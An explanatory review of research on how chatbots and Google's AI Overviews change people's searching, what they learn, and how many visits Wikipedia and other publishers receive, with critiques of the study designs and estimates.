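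Nicolas Padilla, H. Tai Lam, Anja Lambrecht and Brett Hollenbeck studied the desktop browsing of more than a million users in 2022 and 2023. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes their 2025 working paper in detail. The researchers identified 2,041 adopters, defined as people who visited ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard at least once a week for three consecutive weeks. They used a difference-in-differences design, which estimates the effect of adoption as the change among adopters minus the change among people who had not yet adopted a chatbot.

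People who adopted chatbots kept searching as before for about 20 weeks. Their use of search engines then gradually fell to 21.7 percent below its earlier average. Searches containing words such as "how", "what" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. Padilla and colleagues suggest that people needed those months to learn which questions a chatbot could handle.

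Total browsing hardly changed, but it shifted between sites. Traffic to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly, but adopters' traffic to the smallest sites, some 4.5 million that together received a quarter of all traffic, fell by 41.8 percent. Wikipedia appeared unaffected in 2023.

Gholami and colleagues used Comscore data from 2019 to 2024 and followed 4,394 people who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. They defined adoption in the same way and estimated this equation:

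y(i,t) = Σ β(k) · 1[t − T(i) = k] + γ · m(i,t) + α(i) + λ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the number of searches, or of different websites, for person i in week t, and T(i) is the week in which that person adopted a chatbot. Each β(k) measures how much the outcome k weeks from adoption differs from its level in the week before adoption. α(i) accounts for lasting differences between people, and λ(t) accounts for whatever affected everyone in a given week. Visits to email sites, m(i,t), are a proxy for how much time a person spent online, and ε(i,t) is the unexplained remainder.

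The number of different websites rose immediately and stayed above its earlier level, though the increase shrank over time. Searches rose briefly and then declined, but the final estimates are too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that they differ in length. The equation used by Gholami and colleagues covers only the first 12 weeks after adoption, while Padilla and colleagues saw no decline in searching until about week 20. Both findings can be right if chatbots add to search at first and replace part of it later.

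The findings on websites are also compatible, since one team counted how many different sites people visited and the other measured the volume of traffic. A person can visit more sites once each while loading fewer pages from small ones. Gholami and colleagues suggest that one-off visits may have replaced repeat visits.

Neither design fully accounts for people choosing when to adopt. A student who starts a dissertation may take up ChatGPT and visit dozens of new websites for the same reason, and no comparison with non-adopters can rule this out. The definition of adoption adds another bias. It counts only people who were at their computers in three consecutive weeks, so some of the immediate rise in browsing may come from leaving out people who were away. The control for email visits should reduce this bias but probably doesn't eliminate it.

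Gholami and colleagues began their 308-person panel in May 2025 and paid participants up to $245 to install software that recorded the pages they visited. Even among chatbot users, only about 8 percent of browsing sessions included a chatbot, and most of those also included a search engine. Sessions with both covered an average of 20.8 websites, compared with 17.1 for sessions with search alone and just over 6 for sessions with a chatbot alone.

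Gholami and colleagues conclude that chatbots complement search, but their definition of a session weakens the evidence. A session ends only after 30 minutes without activity, and a typical search session lasted nearly two hours. Someone who googled a shop, kept browsing, and an hour later asked ChatGPT to draft an email would count as combining the two. Longer sessions also give people more time to use both tools and visit more websites. With session length and the individual held constant, sessions with both tools covered only about two more websites than search-only sessions, and chatbot-only sessions no longer differed significantly from search-only ones.

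They also argue that chatbots spread visits over a wider range of sites than search engines do. They measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of visits, which equals 1 if all visits go to one destination. Among chatbot users, the index for the five minutes after a query was 0.639 following a chatbot question and 0.644 following a search. Over the whole session the order reversed, with 0.634 for chatbots and 0.630 for search. These differences are too small to support the claim. In the abstract, they claim only that traffic from chatbots is no more concentrated than traffic from search engines.

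Current evidence suggests that people keep using search engines to reach websites they have in mind, but after some months take some of their questions to a chatbot instead. The evidence for this shift comes mainly from one study of early adopters, who used models that made many more mistakes than today's. UCLA Anderson Review argues that the shift is even stronger three years later, which is plausible because chatbots have improved. But much of its evidence is the fall in publishers' traffic, which also reflects changes Google made to its results page.

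### How often Google gives an AI answer

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 11,372 English queries in 2024 and 2025 to measure how often Google users get a composed answer without asking for one. Because the queries stayed the same, any increase had to come from Google rather than from changes in what people asked.

In the United States, the share of Google queries that returned an AI Overview rose from 42 percent in late 2024 to 67 percent in 2025. Across all countries in 2025, questions returned one 60 percent of the time, statements 37 percent, and searches for a particular website 12 percent. General-knowledge queries, the kind people would otherwise take to an encyclopedia, returned one 65 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for shopping queries.

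Aral and colleagues also report that AI Overviews spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. They ran the 2024 queries only in the seven countries where they understood the feature to be available, so only the 2025 figure is a measured count. In 2025, France, Turkey, China and Cuba got no AI answers, and Iceland got them for just 7.4 percent of queries, while most countries with AI answers got them for between 55 and 70 percent.

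The change was most striking for Covid queries. AI Overviews answered 1 percent of them in 2024 and 66 percent in 2025. Aral and colleagues link this to Donald Trump's executive order ending government efforts against online misinformation, which he signed on the first day of his second term. Google clearly changed something, but there were only 74 Covid queries, and two snapshots about ten months apart cannot show when or why Google made the change.

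These percentages don't measure the share of real searches that get an AI answer, because two thirds of the queries were questions, many of them from research collections and the question-and-answer site Quora. Real users often type a word or two or the name of a website. Aral and colleagues also used English queries everywhere, including Japan and Brazil, and simulated each location through a commercial service. Results vary greatly with the choice of queries. UCLA Anderson Review reports a figure of about a fifth of results pages, while *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found AI Overviews for 97 percent of its English queries. On Baidu, the Chinese search engine, the same audit found AI answers for 82 percent of Chinese queries and 4 percent of English ones.

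Google could settle this question from its own records. Aral and colleagues want AI search companies to publish quarterly figures on the share of queries that get an AI summary, by country and topic, and on how often people click the sources.

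## Experiments on what people learn from chatbots and from search

Experiments can test whether people learn less from a chatbot's answer than from a list of links, because researchers assign the tool at random. The groups start out roughly alike, so a clear difference in what they know afterwards probably comes from the tool. Usage data cannot show this, because people choose which questions to take to which tool. Several teams have run such experiments, and their results conflict, partly because they asked people to learn different things and measured learning in different ways.

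### Thinner advice from AI summaries

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, both professors of marketing, ran the largest set of experiments. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people researched an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice on it for a friend. Some used an LLM and others used ordinary web links. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that participants could search or prompt for as long as they liked.

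Depth of knowledge is hard to measure directly, so Melumad and Yun combined several signs of it, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. People who read LLM summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. People who used web links wrote longer advice that differed more from person to person.

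Another 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing which tool its writer had used. They found the LLM users' advice less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to adopt it.

The difference in learning could have arisen simply because ChatGPT showed people less varied information than Google did. To test this, Melumad and Yun had 1,979 people type a single query, then gave them all the same prepared facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, both groups used Google, but one read ordinary results and the other read AI Overviews. People who read links still did better in both experiments. The second experiment is closest to how most Americans encounter AI answers.

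Melumad's explanation is "friction". People who work from links have to choose pages, interpret them and fit them together, and this effort gives them a deeper and more personal understanding of the subject than they would get from a summary, where that work is already done.

The shorter learning times fit this explanation, but they fit others too. Several pages on vegetable gardens are likely to repeat the main points in different words, and repetition helps people remember. The advice also reflects willingness to write, not just knowledge. A person who feels little ownership of their advice may write three lines when they could have written ten. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of what they wrote, although the results held in later experiments on subjects that mattered to participants personally.

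An earlier German experiment had similar results. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) compared students who used ChatGPT to research a scientific question with students who used search engines. The task took the ChatGPT users less mental effort, but they explored the question in less depth.

### No clear difference on familiar debates

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) expected to find the same disadvantage on contested subjects but did not. They assigned each of 194 participants one of four statements: that bottled water should be banned, that social media is good for society, that more people should become vegetarian, or that students should have to wear uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against, researched the subject with either a search engine or a chatbot running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and then listed arguments again and explained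 their own position.

Search users gave an average of 2.58 new arguments and chatbot users 2.77. On a critical reasoning scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores for coherent explanations that mentioned more than one perspective, search users scored 2.85 and chatbot users 2.82. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups also gave almost identical ratings of how much they had learned.

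A sample of 194 can easily miss a small difference. Researchers often express the gap between two groups as d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The smallest gap that an experiment can reliably detect is roughly

d = (z(1 − α/2) + z(power)) · √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, power is the chance of detecting a real gap, and z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution falls. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen set α at 0.025 because they were testing two predictions, and they wanted 90 percent power. With 97 people in each group, the smallest gap they could detect with that power was (2.24 + 1.28) × √(2/97), or about 0.5, which is usually called a medium-sized effect. If the true gap were 0.2, they would have had only about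 a one in five chance of detecting it. Melumad and Yun's first experiment had 1,104 participants and could detect a gap of about 0.2 with 90 percent power at the usual α of 0.05, so a statistically significant result in a sample that large may still reflect a small effect.

The averages are more informative than the power calculation. Based on the published standard errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between chatbot and search users runs from about 0.4 fewer new arguments for chatbot users (roughly 0.2 standard deviations) to 0.8 more. A large loss on this measure is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. For critical reasoning, the interval extends about 0.3 standard deviations in each direction.

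The tasks also differed in how familiar their subjects were. Most adults have heard the arguments about school uniforms and social media, but fewer know when to plant beans. *Consulting Dr. Google*, which reports two experiments on mental health searches, found that searching the web taught people something about social phobia but nothing measurable about depression or anorexia, which are better known. If searching teaches people little about a familiar subject, using a chatbot instead can't reduce their learning much. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen acknowledge that familiarity may have limited what their participants could learn.

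Their measures also favour chatbots, which are good at listing arguments. Asked about vegetarianism, a chatbot will usually list points on each side, and a participant who remembers a few of them scores well for new arguments. The same list, written up as advice, would look generic by Melumad and Yun's measures, which reward detail and originality. Both results could be right if an AI answer gives people the main points of a subject but little else.

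Time may also explain part of the conflict. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's experiment, chatbot users spent an average of 479 seconds on the task, compared with 329 for search users. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, LLM users spent less time than search users. If effort produces deeper learning, chatbot users who worked longer should not learn less deeply than search users. They may even have learned less per minute, perhaps because they had to read long replies, as Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest.

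The null result also has some weaknesses. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen had planned to compare the number of arguments before and after, but most participants did not repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted new ones instead. They used gpt-5-mini to score the answers, although its scores closely matched those of a researcher who rescored 20 of them. 68 percent of participants lived in South Africa, which the researchers had not intended.

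A smaller experiment, on subjects that leave more room for learning, also found neither tool better overall. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 university students learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one subject and Google for the other, with ten minutes for each. The students' queries to ChatGPT were richer and often spelled out what they did not understand, but expert graders did not find the essays they wrote after using it broadly better. With 20 students, even a fairly large difference could go unnoticed.

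### Quicker answers and inherited mistakes

Researchers can measure accuracy directly when a question has one right answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to choose a delivery vehicle in each of five tasks by picking whichever of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences.

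LLM users took an average of 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for search users, and rated the experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1. In the first four tasks, they were just as accurate, choosing correctly about 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for search users.

Spatharioti and colleagues had chosen the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong. It often gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, as the task required. Search users chose correctly 93 percent of the time and LLM users 47 percent.

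The LLM users made these mistakes because they accepted wrong information from the tool, not because they read carelessly. Of the 51 people in that group, 30 asked a single question and accepted the answer, which left 23 of them wrong and 7 right. Most of the 23 had pasted the task's instructions into the tool. Eleven people asked at least four questions, and all of them got correct information and chose the right car. Nobody who saw the suspiciously small cargo figure asked about it again. Afterwards, LLM users and search users rated their tools equally reliable.

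The researchers picked a question that the model would fail, so the 47 percent figure doesn't measure how often LLM users are wrong in general. Models have improved enormously since GPT-3.5, and a current one with retrieval would probably get the 4Runner right. People's behavior may change more slowly. They accepted a plausible number after one question, and they would have even less reason to ask a second if the tool were nearly always right.

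Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a remedy on another 120 people, colouring a measurement red when the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. The difficult comparison was answered correctly by 26 percent of participants who saw no colours, 53 percent of those who saw red warnings, and 58 percent of those who saw red warnings plus green for high-confidence measurements. Most people who saw the colours asked again.

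That is a big improvement for such a simple change, but the researchers had designed the difficult task so that the model's mistakes would have low probabilities. A model can also give a mistake a high probability, and the green highlight could then make people trust that mistake more.

### Whether people open the sources

Links make an AI answer easier to check, and many people say in surveys that they do check. In one of Melumad and Yun's seven experiments, however, participants used a version of ChatGPT that showed live web links beside its summary, and they still came away with shallower knowledge than people who had used Google. According to Melumad, once participants had the summary, they were not motivated to dig into the original pages.

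Students check information more when told to. In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) tracked the eye movements of 96 students at a vocational college and told them all to verify what they found. A third used only generative AI, a third only web search, and a third both.

The AI-only group finished fastest, found the work easiest and trusted its results most. It also paid less attention to source evidence, tried less often to cross-check sources, and revised its answers less. Students with both tools spent 27.9 percent of their viewing time on source evidence, and 78 percent tried to cross-check. They also scored highest on a similar task immediately afterwards.

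These results show that people can check an AI answer well if they have a search engine and are told to use it. They are weaker evidence about learning, because students kept their assigned tools during the follow-up task, and the group with both tools may have scored higher because it had more help. Ma and colleagues also found that students who looked at sources for longer did better, even after adjusting for assigned tools, but careful students probably both check more and score higher.

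Newcomers to a subject also face a circular problem. Divekar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students said they could not verify an LLM's output without knowing the subject, and could not learn the subject without being able to trust the output. A link helps only if the reader can judge the page it leads to, and the same is true of a search result.

### One-sided questions and one-sided answers

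Chatbots and search engines can't help much with a question that assumes its answer. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this problem with Google, ChatGPT and other systems. Someone who thinks coffee is good for them might look up the benefits of caffeine, while someone who is worried might look up the risks. Each gets results that match their question, so neither changes their mind much.

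Encouraging people to allow for this themselves had only a limited effect. Changing the system worked better. People revised their beliefs more when they used a search engine or chatbot that Leung and Urminsky had built to give broader results. Revised beliefs aren't necessarily more accurate, but people can hardly correct a mistaken belief if they see only one side of the evidence. A chatbot is well suited to showing them more because it can mention risks when asked about benefits, though its developer decides whether it does so by default.

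AI answers can also sway people's attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users’ attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted attitudes towards the side they presented, even though ordinary results were on the same page. The researchers wrote the summaries to lean one way, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real ones are slanted.

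*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which British adults discussed political issues with an LLM instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their views 2.94 percentage points further than a fixed AI-written message, which made it 41 percent more persuasive. These figures imply a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. Participants needed to take only two turns to be paid but took seven on average.

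An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, and it may change opinions no more than a search engine does. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's experiment, 66 percent of chatbot users and 68 percent of search users kept exactly the same attitude. About 5 percent of chatbot users and 3 percent of search users switched sides, a difference of two people.

### What people remember later

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of reading, and many recruited them through websites that pay a fixed fee for each task. A fixed fee rewards finishing early, which a ready-made summary makes easy. Melumad and Yun's results may therefore exaggerate the loss in learning for people who actually plan to plant a garden. Using paid participants can also hide differences between the tools. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen point out that experienced participants may guess what researchers expect and behave accordingly,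 whichever tool they have.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a widely reported study of memory, 54 adults wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them minutes later. More than 80 percent of them could not quote anything, according to ABS-CBN's *'Writing is thinking'*. But ChatGPT could do the writing for them, and people would be expected to forget sentences they never composed. The result is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot to explain a subject and then write about it unaided.

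*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) offers a better test of lasting knowledge. At Middlebury College in the United States, 211 students spent up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on the topic. One group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open. The other group could not use AI but had Google and Wikipedia open. Correct answers earned tickets in a cash lottery, so the students had a reason to learn.

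On a test taken without help straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, but on a five-question test that is only a third of a question. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Contractor and Reyes also found that, contrary to the friction argument, AI users had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching.

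This conflicts with Melumad and Yun less directly than it seems to, because Contractor and Reyes tested what happens when students add AI to other sources, while Melumad and Yun tested what happens when a summary replaces those sources. Contractor and Reyes's AI group could still search the web and read Wikipedia, and every student received an introductory text.

How students used the AI also seems to matter. About half of the AI users mainly asked for explanations, and their test gains lasted the week. About a third had the AI do the work for them, and they wrote better essays while they had it but not once they had to write alone. But students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

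Contractor and Reyes compare their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments and report an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but individual results vary widely. High-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it, while students with an AI tutor built around their course text gained 0.34. Few of these experiments compare AI with web search, so the average does not show whether people learn more from AI or from search.

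A week is also a short time to judge a habit. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the intellectual virtues people need when using LLMs, cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 with generally positive results for learning, but notes that there are no longitudinal studies of long-term effects yet. Such a study would have to follow people for years and keep a comparison group on ordinary search, which would be hard now that AI Overviews are so common.

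## Measurements of visits to Wikipedia and other sources

Wikipedia is a good place to measure how many visits websites lose to AI answers, because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily page views for every article and monthly counts of readers who arrived from search engines. Most other publishers keep these figures private.

### The fall in readership

Pew Research Center notes that the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8 percent from the same months of 2024. The Foundation calculated this figure after improving its bot detection and reclassifying some views it had counted as human. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation says that page views and referrals from Google are still declining and calls the shift structural, but it gives no new percentage.

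The decline looks smaller over a longer period. Pew counted 1.9 trillion views of Wikipedia articles over the past decade, or about 185 billion a year. In January 2026, The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, put the yearly total at 177 billion, close to the ten-year average. The article's author thinks Wikipedia should have twice its current audience.

Bots make all these totals uncertain. Pew counts more than 88 billion views by crawlers and other programs in 2025, about one for every two human views. An 8 percent fall in human views is some 15 billion a year, and misclassifying a sixth of the bot traffic would produce an error of the same size. The Signpost article excludes known bots but suggests that many others are still counted as human readers. If the number of these undetected bots is growing, human readership has fallen by more than 8 percent.

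Even a perfect count of visits could not show how much of the fall is due to AI. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* reports that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 22.7 percent between March 2022 and March 2025, based on estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. ChatGPT did not exist for the first eight months of that period, and AI Overviews reached all American users only in May 2024. Visits were also probably higher than usual in March 2022, because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and people had more to look up. Of the 50 information sites in the same analysis, 36 lost traffic.

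Wikipedia also competes with sources other than AI. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) treats search engines, social media and AI as three separate pressures, and includes the gap between Wikipedia's text and the video that people watch elsewhere. Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) is less careful. It cites a Similarweb estimate that worldwide search traffic fell by 15 percent in a year and attributes the drop to AI search, but a total alone doesn't show the cause. To find the cause, researchers need a comparison with readers or articles that AI affected less.

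### Wikipedia after ChatGPT

In one of the first such comparisons, researchers at King's College London studied 12 language editions of Wikipedia and found no sign that people had used them less since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. But use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available than in languages where it was not, which the researchers took as evidence that ChatGPT had slowed Wikipedia's growth to a limited extent.

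OpenAI and governments decided where people could use ChatGPT, so the countries without it also differed from the others in politics and internet use, which weakens the comparison.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also discuss a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025), who compared articles instead of languages. They reasoned that ChatGPT should hurt an article most when it can produce similar text. After the launch, popular new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more views than those that did not, and editing of them also fell more. This comparison avoids the differences between countries, but because it measures only the gap between two kinds of article, it would not detect a loss of readers that affected both equally.

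These results are consistent with the browsing data of Padilla and colleagues, who found no effect on Wikipedia visits among people who adopted chatbots in 2023. That was before AI Overviews began showing AI answers to people who had not sought them.

### English Wikipedia compared with German and French

People in the European Union began getting AI Overviews by default only in 2025, well after Americans. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use this delay to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost because of the feature. In the revised version of their paper, they match 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions, and follow each pair from December 2023 to December 2024. They count only visits directly from search engines.

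They estimate this equation separately for German and for French:

E[R(i,l,m)] = exp(α(i,l) + δ(m) + β · English(l) · Post(m))

R(i,l,m) is the number of search visits to article i in language l in month m, and E means its expected value. α(i,l) accounts for how popular each article normally is in each language. δ(m) accounts for anything that changes traffic in both languages in month m. English(l) equals 1 for the English edition and 0 for the other, and Post(m) equals 1 from May 2024. β measures how much English traffic changed after the launch, beyond the change in German or French.

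The terms are in an exponent, so their effects multiply, and β corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (exp(β) − 1). The German comparison gives β = −0.0561, which means English articles received 5.45 percent fewer search visits than if they had followed the German ones. The French comparison gives β = −0.0494, a fall of 4.82 percent.

The published standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 3 to 8 percent for German and 2 to 7 percent for French. These intervals may be too narrow, because the method allows for shocks shared within each month and the data cover only 13 months.

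The estimates assume parallel trends, meaning that without AI Overviews, English search traffic would have risen and fallen in proportion to German and French traffic. This can't be tested directly, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared the trends in the five months before the launch. English traffic drifted by about −0.1 percent a month relative to German and +0.3 percent relative to French, and neither drift was statistically significant. When they treated March 2024 as the launch date, they found no significant fall.

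Individual months did deviate from the common trend, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated how much drift after the launch the result could withstand. For German, the result holds as long as no month-to-month drift exceeds 40 percent of the largest one before the launch. For French, the limit is 35 percent. They consider this robust, but the margin is modest, because if the drift after May had been as large as the largest before it, the data could not rule out an effect of zero.

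The drift could also have hidden part of the effect. English was gaining slightly on French before the launch, and if Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume the trend would have continued, their French estimate rises to more than 10 percent.

Events that interest readers of one language more than another can also bias the comparison. Germany hosted the European football championship in June and July 2024, and Paris hosted the Olympics soon afterwards. Both probably sent extra readers to German or French articles, which would look like a decline in English readership. The American presidential election in November would have had the opposite effect. The monthly term δ(m) cannot remove these effects because it captures only changes that the two languages share.

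### Why earlier estimates were larger

The April 2026 version of the same paper estimated the loss at about 15 percent. It used daily page views from all sources and compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It also subtracted absolute changes instead of comparing percentages, which explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

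The average English article in that sample lost 242 views a day, or 16.6 percent, after Google began testing AI Overviews. The average article in the other languages lost about 21 views a day from about 153, or 13.5 percent. Subtracting 21 from 242 attributes nearly all of the English decline to Google. But in percentage terms English did only slightly worse than the other languages, and a proportional model that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran as a check attributed a fall of 3.5 percent to Google.

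The April version also reported falls of 19.6 percent for articles on culture and 7.4 percent for articles on science and technology. The difference is plausible, since a short summary can probably replace an article on a film star more easily than one on quantum mechanics. But these percentages come from the same subtraction, so they are probably too high.

One result in the revision is still much larger than the rest. Google did not bring AI Overviews to Japan until August 2024, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared 315,054 English articles with their Japanese versions up to July. Average monthly search visits fell from 5,836 to 4,947 in English and rose from 926 to 941 in Japanese, a fall of about 16.5 percent for English relative to Japanese.

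This is three times the German and French estimates, although it covers only the first three months, when fewer people had the feature. Part of the estimate may be seasonal. American schools close in late May or June, while Japanese schools stay open until late July, so English traffic could fall in those months for reasons unrelated to Google. The five months of earlier data include no summer months, so they can't show whether this happens. The German and French comparisons run until December and should be less affected by seasonal differences.

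Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use the average of the German and French coefficients, −0.0527, to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost. After the launch, the English articles they studied received about 1.85 billion search visits per month. Without the estimated effect, the articles would have received 1.85 billion × exp(0.0527), or about 1.95 billion. The difference is roughly 100 million visits per month, or 1.2 billion per year if the loss continued at the same rate.

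That is less than 1 percent of the nearly 15 billion monthly page views that the Foundation reports for all languages. The count is incomplete because it leaves out articles without a German or French version and any further pages that the lost visitors might have read. Google also shows AI Overviews in many more countries now than in 2024. Wikipedia has no advertising income to lose, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a comparable site with advertisements would lose between $11 million and $37 million a year.

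### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

A comparison between languages cannot rule out every other explanation. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw the summaries. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks. The main experiment included 1,065 people, who each took part for two weeks in January and February 2026.

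Google worked as usual for 396 participants. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview before it appeared and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. For the remaining 295, it sent every query to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or were not sure.

The extension also recorded when it had removed a summary, so Agarwal and Sen could take the searches for which Google produced an AI Overview and compare those where the summary was visible with those where it was hidden. Google produced an AI Overview for about 42 percent of searches.

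| Type of search | Measure | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an overview | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no overview | Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The bottom two rows are a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small differences between the groups there are consistent with chance. On pages with an AI Overview, the difference is large. Agarwal and Sen count a search as zero-click if the person opened no outside website through an unpaid link. They count links inside the AI Overview as unpaid links, so the loss already accounts for any visits the AI Overview generates. They report that these links brought only about 8 percent of all clicks.

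Showing an AI Overview reduced organic clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a fall of 38 percent. A revised version from June 2026 gives a fall from 0.62 to 0.37, or 39.8 percent, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Hiding the summaries increased clicks by more than 60 percent, because the same difference is a larger share of the smaller number. Some coverage, including that of the marketing vendor Karooya, wrongly gives this increase as 39.8 percent.

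Almost all of the loss occurred when the summary was at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80 percent of the time. There it reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Lower on the page, it made no difference (0.69 and 0.68 clicks per search). However, Google chooses the position and may put the summary lower for questions that make people click anyway. Among the ordinary results, the first lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 to 0.12 per search.

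After two weeks, Agarwal and Sen switched the groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that people who began to see AI Overviews clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. The revision also shows that the loss came from informational searches, which made up 71 percent of the total. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on searches for particular websites or things to buy, although they had fewer of those searches.

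The experiment found no clear evidence that AI Overviews led people to search more often. More searches could have allowed Google to keep sending publishers as many visitors as before. People who saw the summaries made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and people who did not see them made about five fewer. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from 22 fewer to 12 more, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

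### Whether people missed the summaries

People who had gone two weeks without AI Overviews were just as satisfied with Google as people who had seen them. Both groups gave average ratings of about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visits from publishers without measurably improving the experience of searching.

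The ratings support the conclusion. But an overall rating is not a sensitive measure of a feature that appears on fewer than half of searches, and someone who saves ten seconds on each of those searches may not think of it when giving a rating two weeks later. Ratings also don't measure whether people found correct answers.

The group that Agarwal and Sen assigned to AI Mode was much less happy, with average ratings of 2.9 for both satisfaction and quality. Many participants in this group left the experiment early by removing the extension, and some installed another extension that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google users across all their searches. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because those who stayed were a selected group. The participants also didn't choose to use AI Mode,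 and people who open it voluntarily may well like it better.

The main experiment, from Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), covers only Americans who use Google in Chrome on a computer, and excludes phone searches. Its sample is also smaller than the roughly 1,500 people they had planned for when they registered the experiment. Still, because it used random assignment, it is the best available evidence that the summaries themselves cause people to click less.

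### Reconciling 5 percent with 38 percent

Agarwal and Sen found a 38 percent loss of clicks on American searches that produced an AI Overview. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a 5 percent loss across all search visits to English Wikipedia articles. Both figures can be right because the second also counts visits from countries without AI Overviews and from searches that produced no summary.

A rough calculation, which neither pair of researchers makes, connects the two:

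share of visits lost = American share of readers × share of searches with an AI Overview × share of clicks lost when one appears

Americans account for about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite audits in which 18 percent of searches produced an AI Overview, while Agarwal and Sen observed 42 percent. These rates give a loss of between 2.7 percent (0.40 × 0.18 × 0.38) and 6.4 percent (0.40 × 0.42 × 0.38), a range that includes the estimates of 4.82 and 5.45 percent.

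The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Only Americans saw AI Overviews. In fact, Google brought them to Britain and India in August 2024, which would increase the loss.
- Searches that lead to Wikipedia produce a summary as often as other searches do. They are mostly informational, and in the revised experiment 53 percent of informational searches produced one. That rate would give a loss of 8.1 percent.
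- Wikipedia loses the same share of clicks as other sites. It often ranks near the top, where the losses are greatest, but AI Overviews also cite it often.
- People on phones in 2024 behaved like people on computers in 2026.

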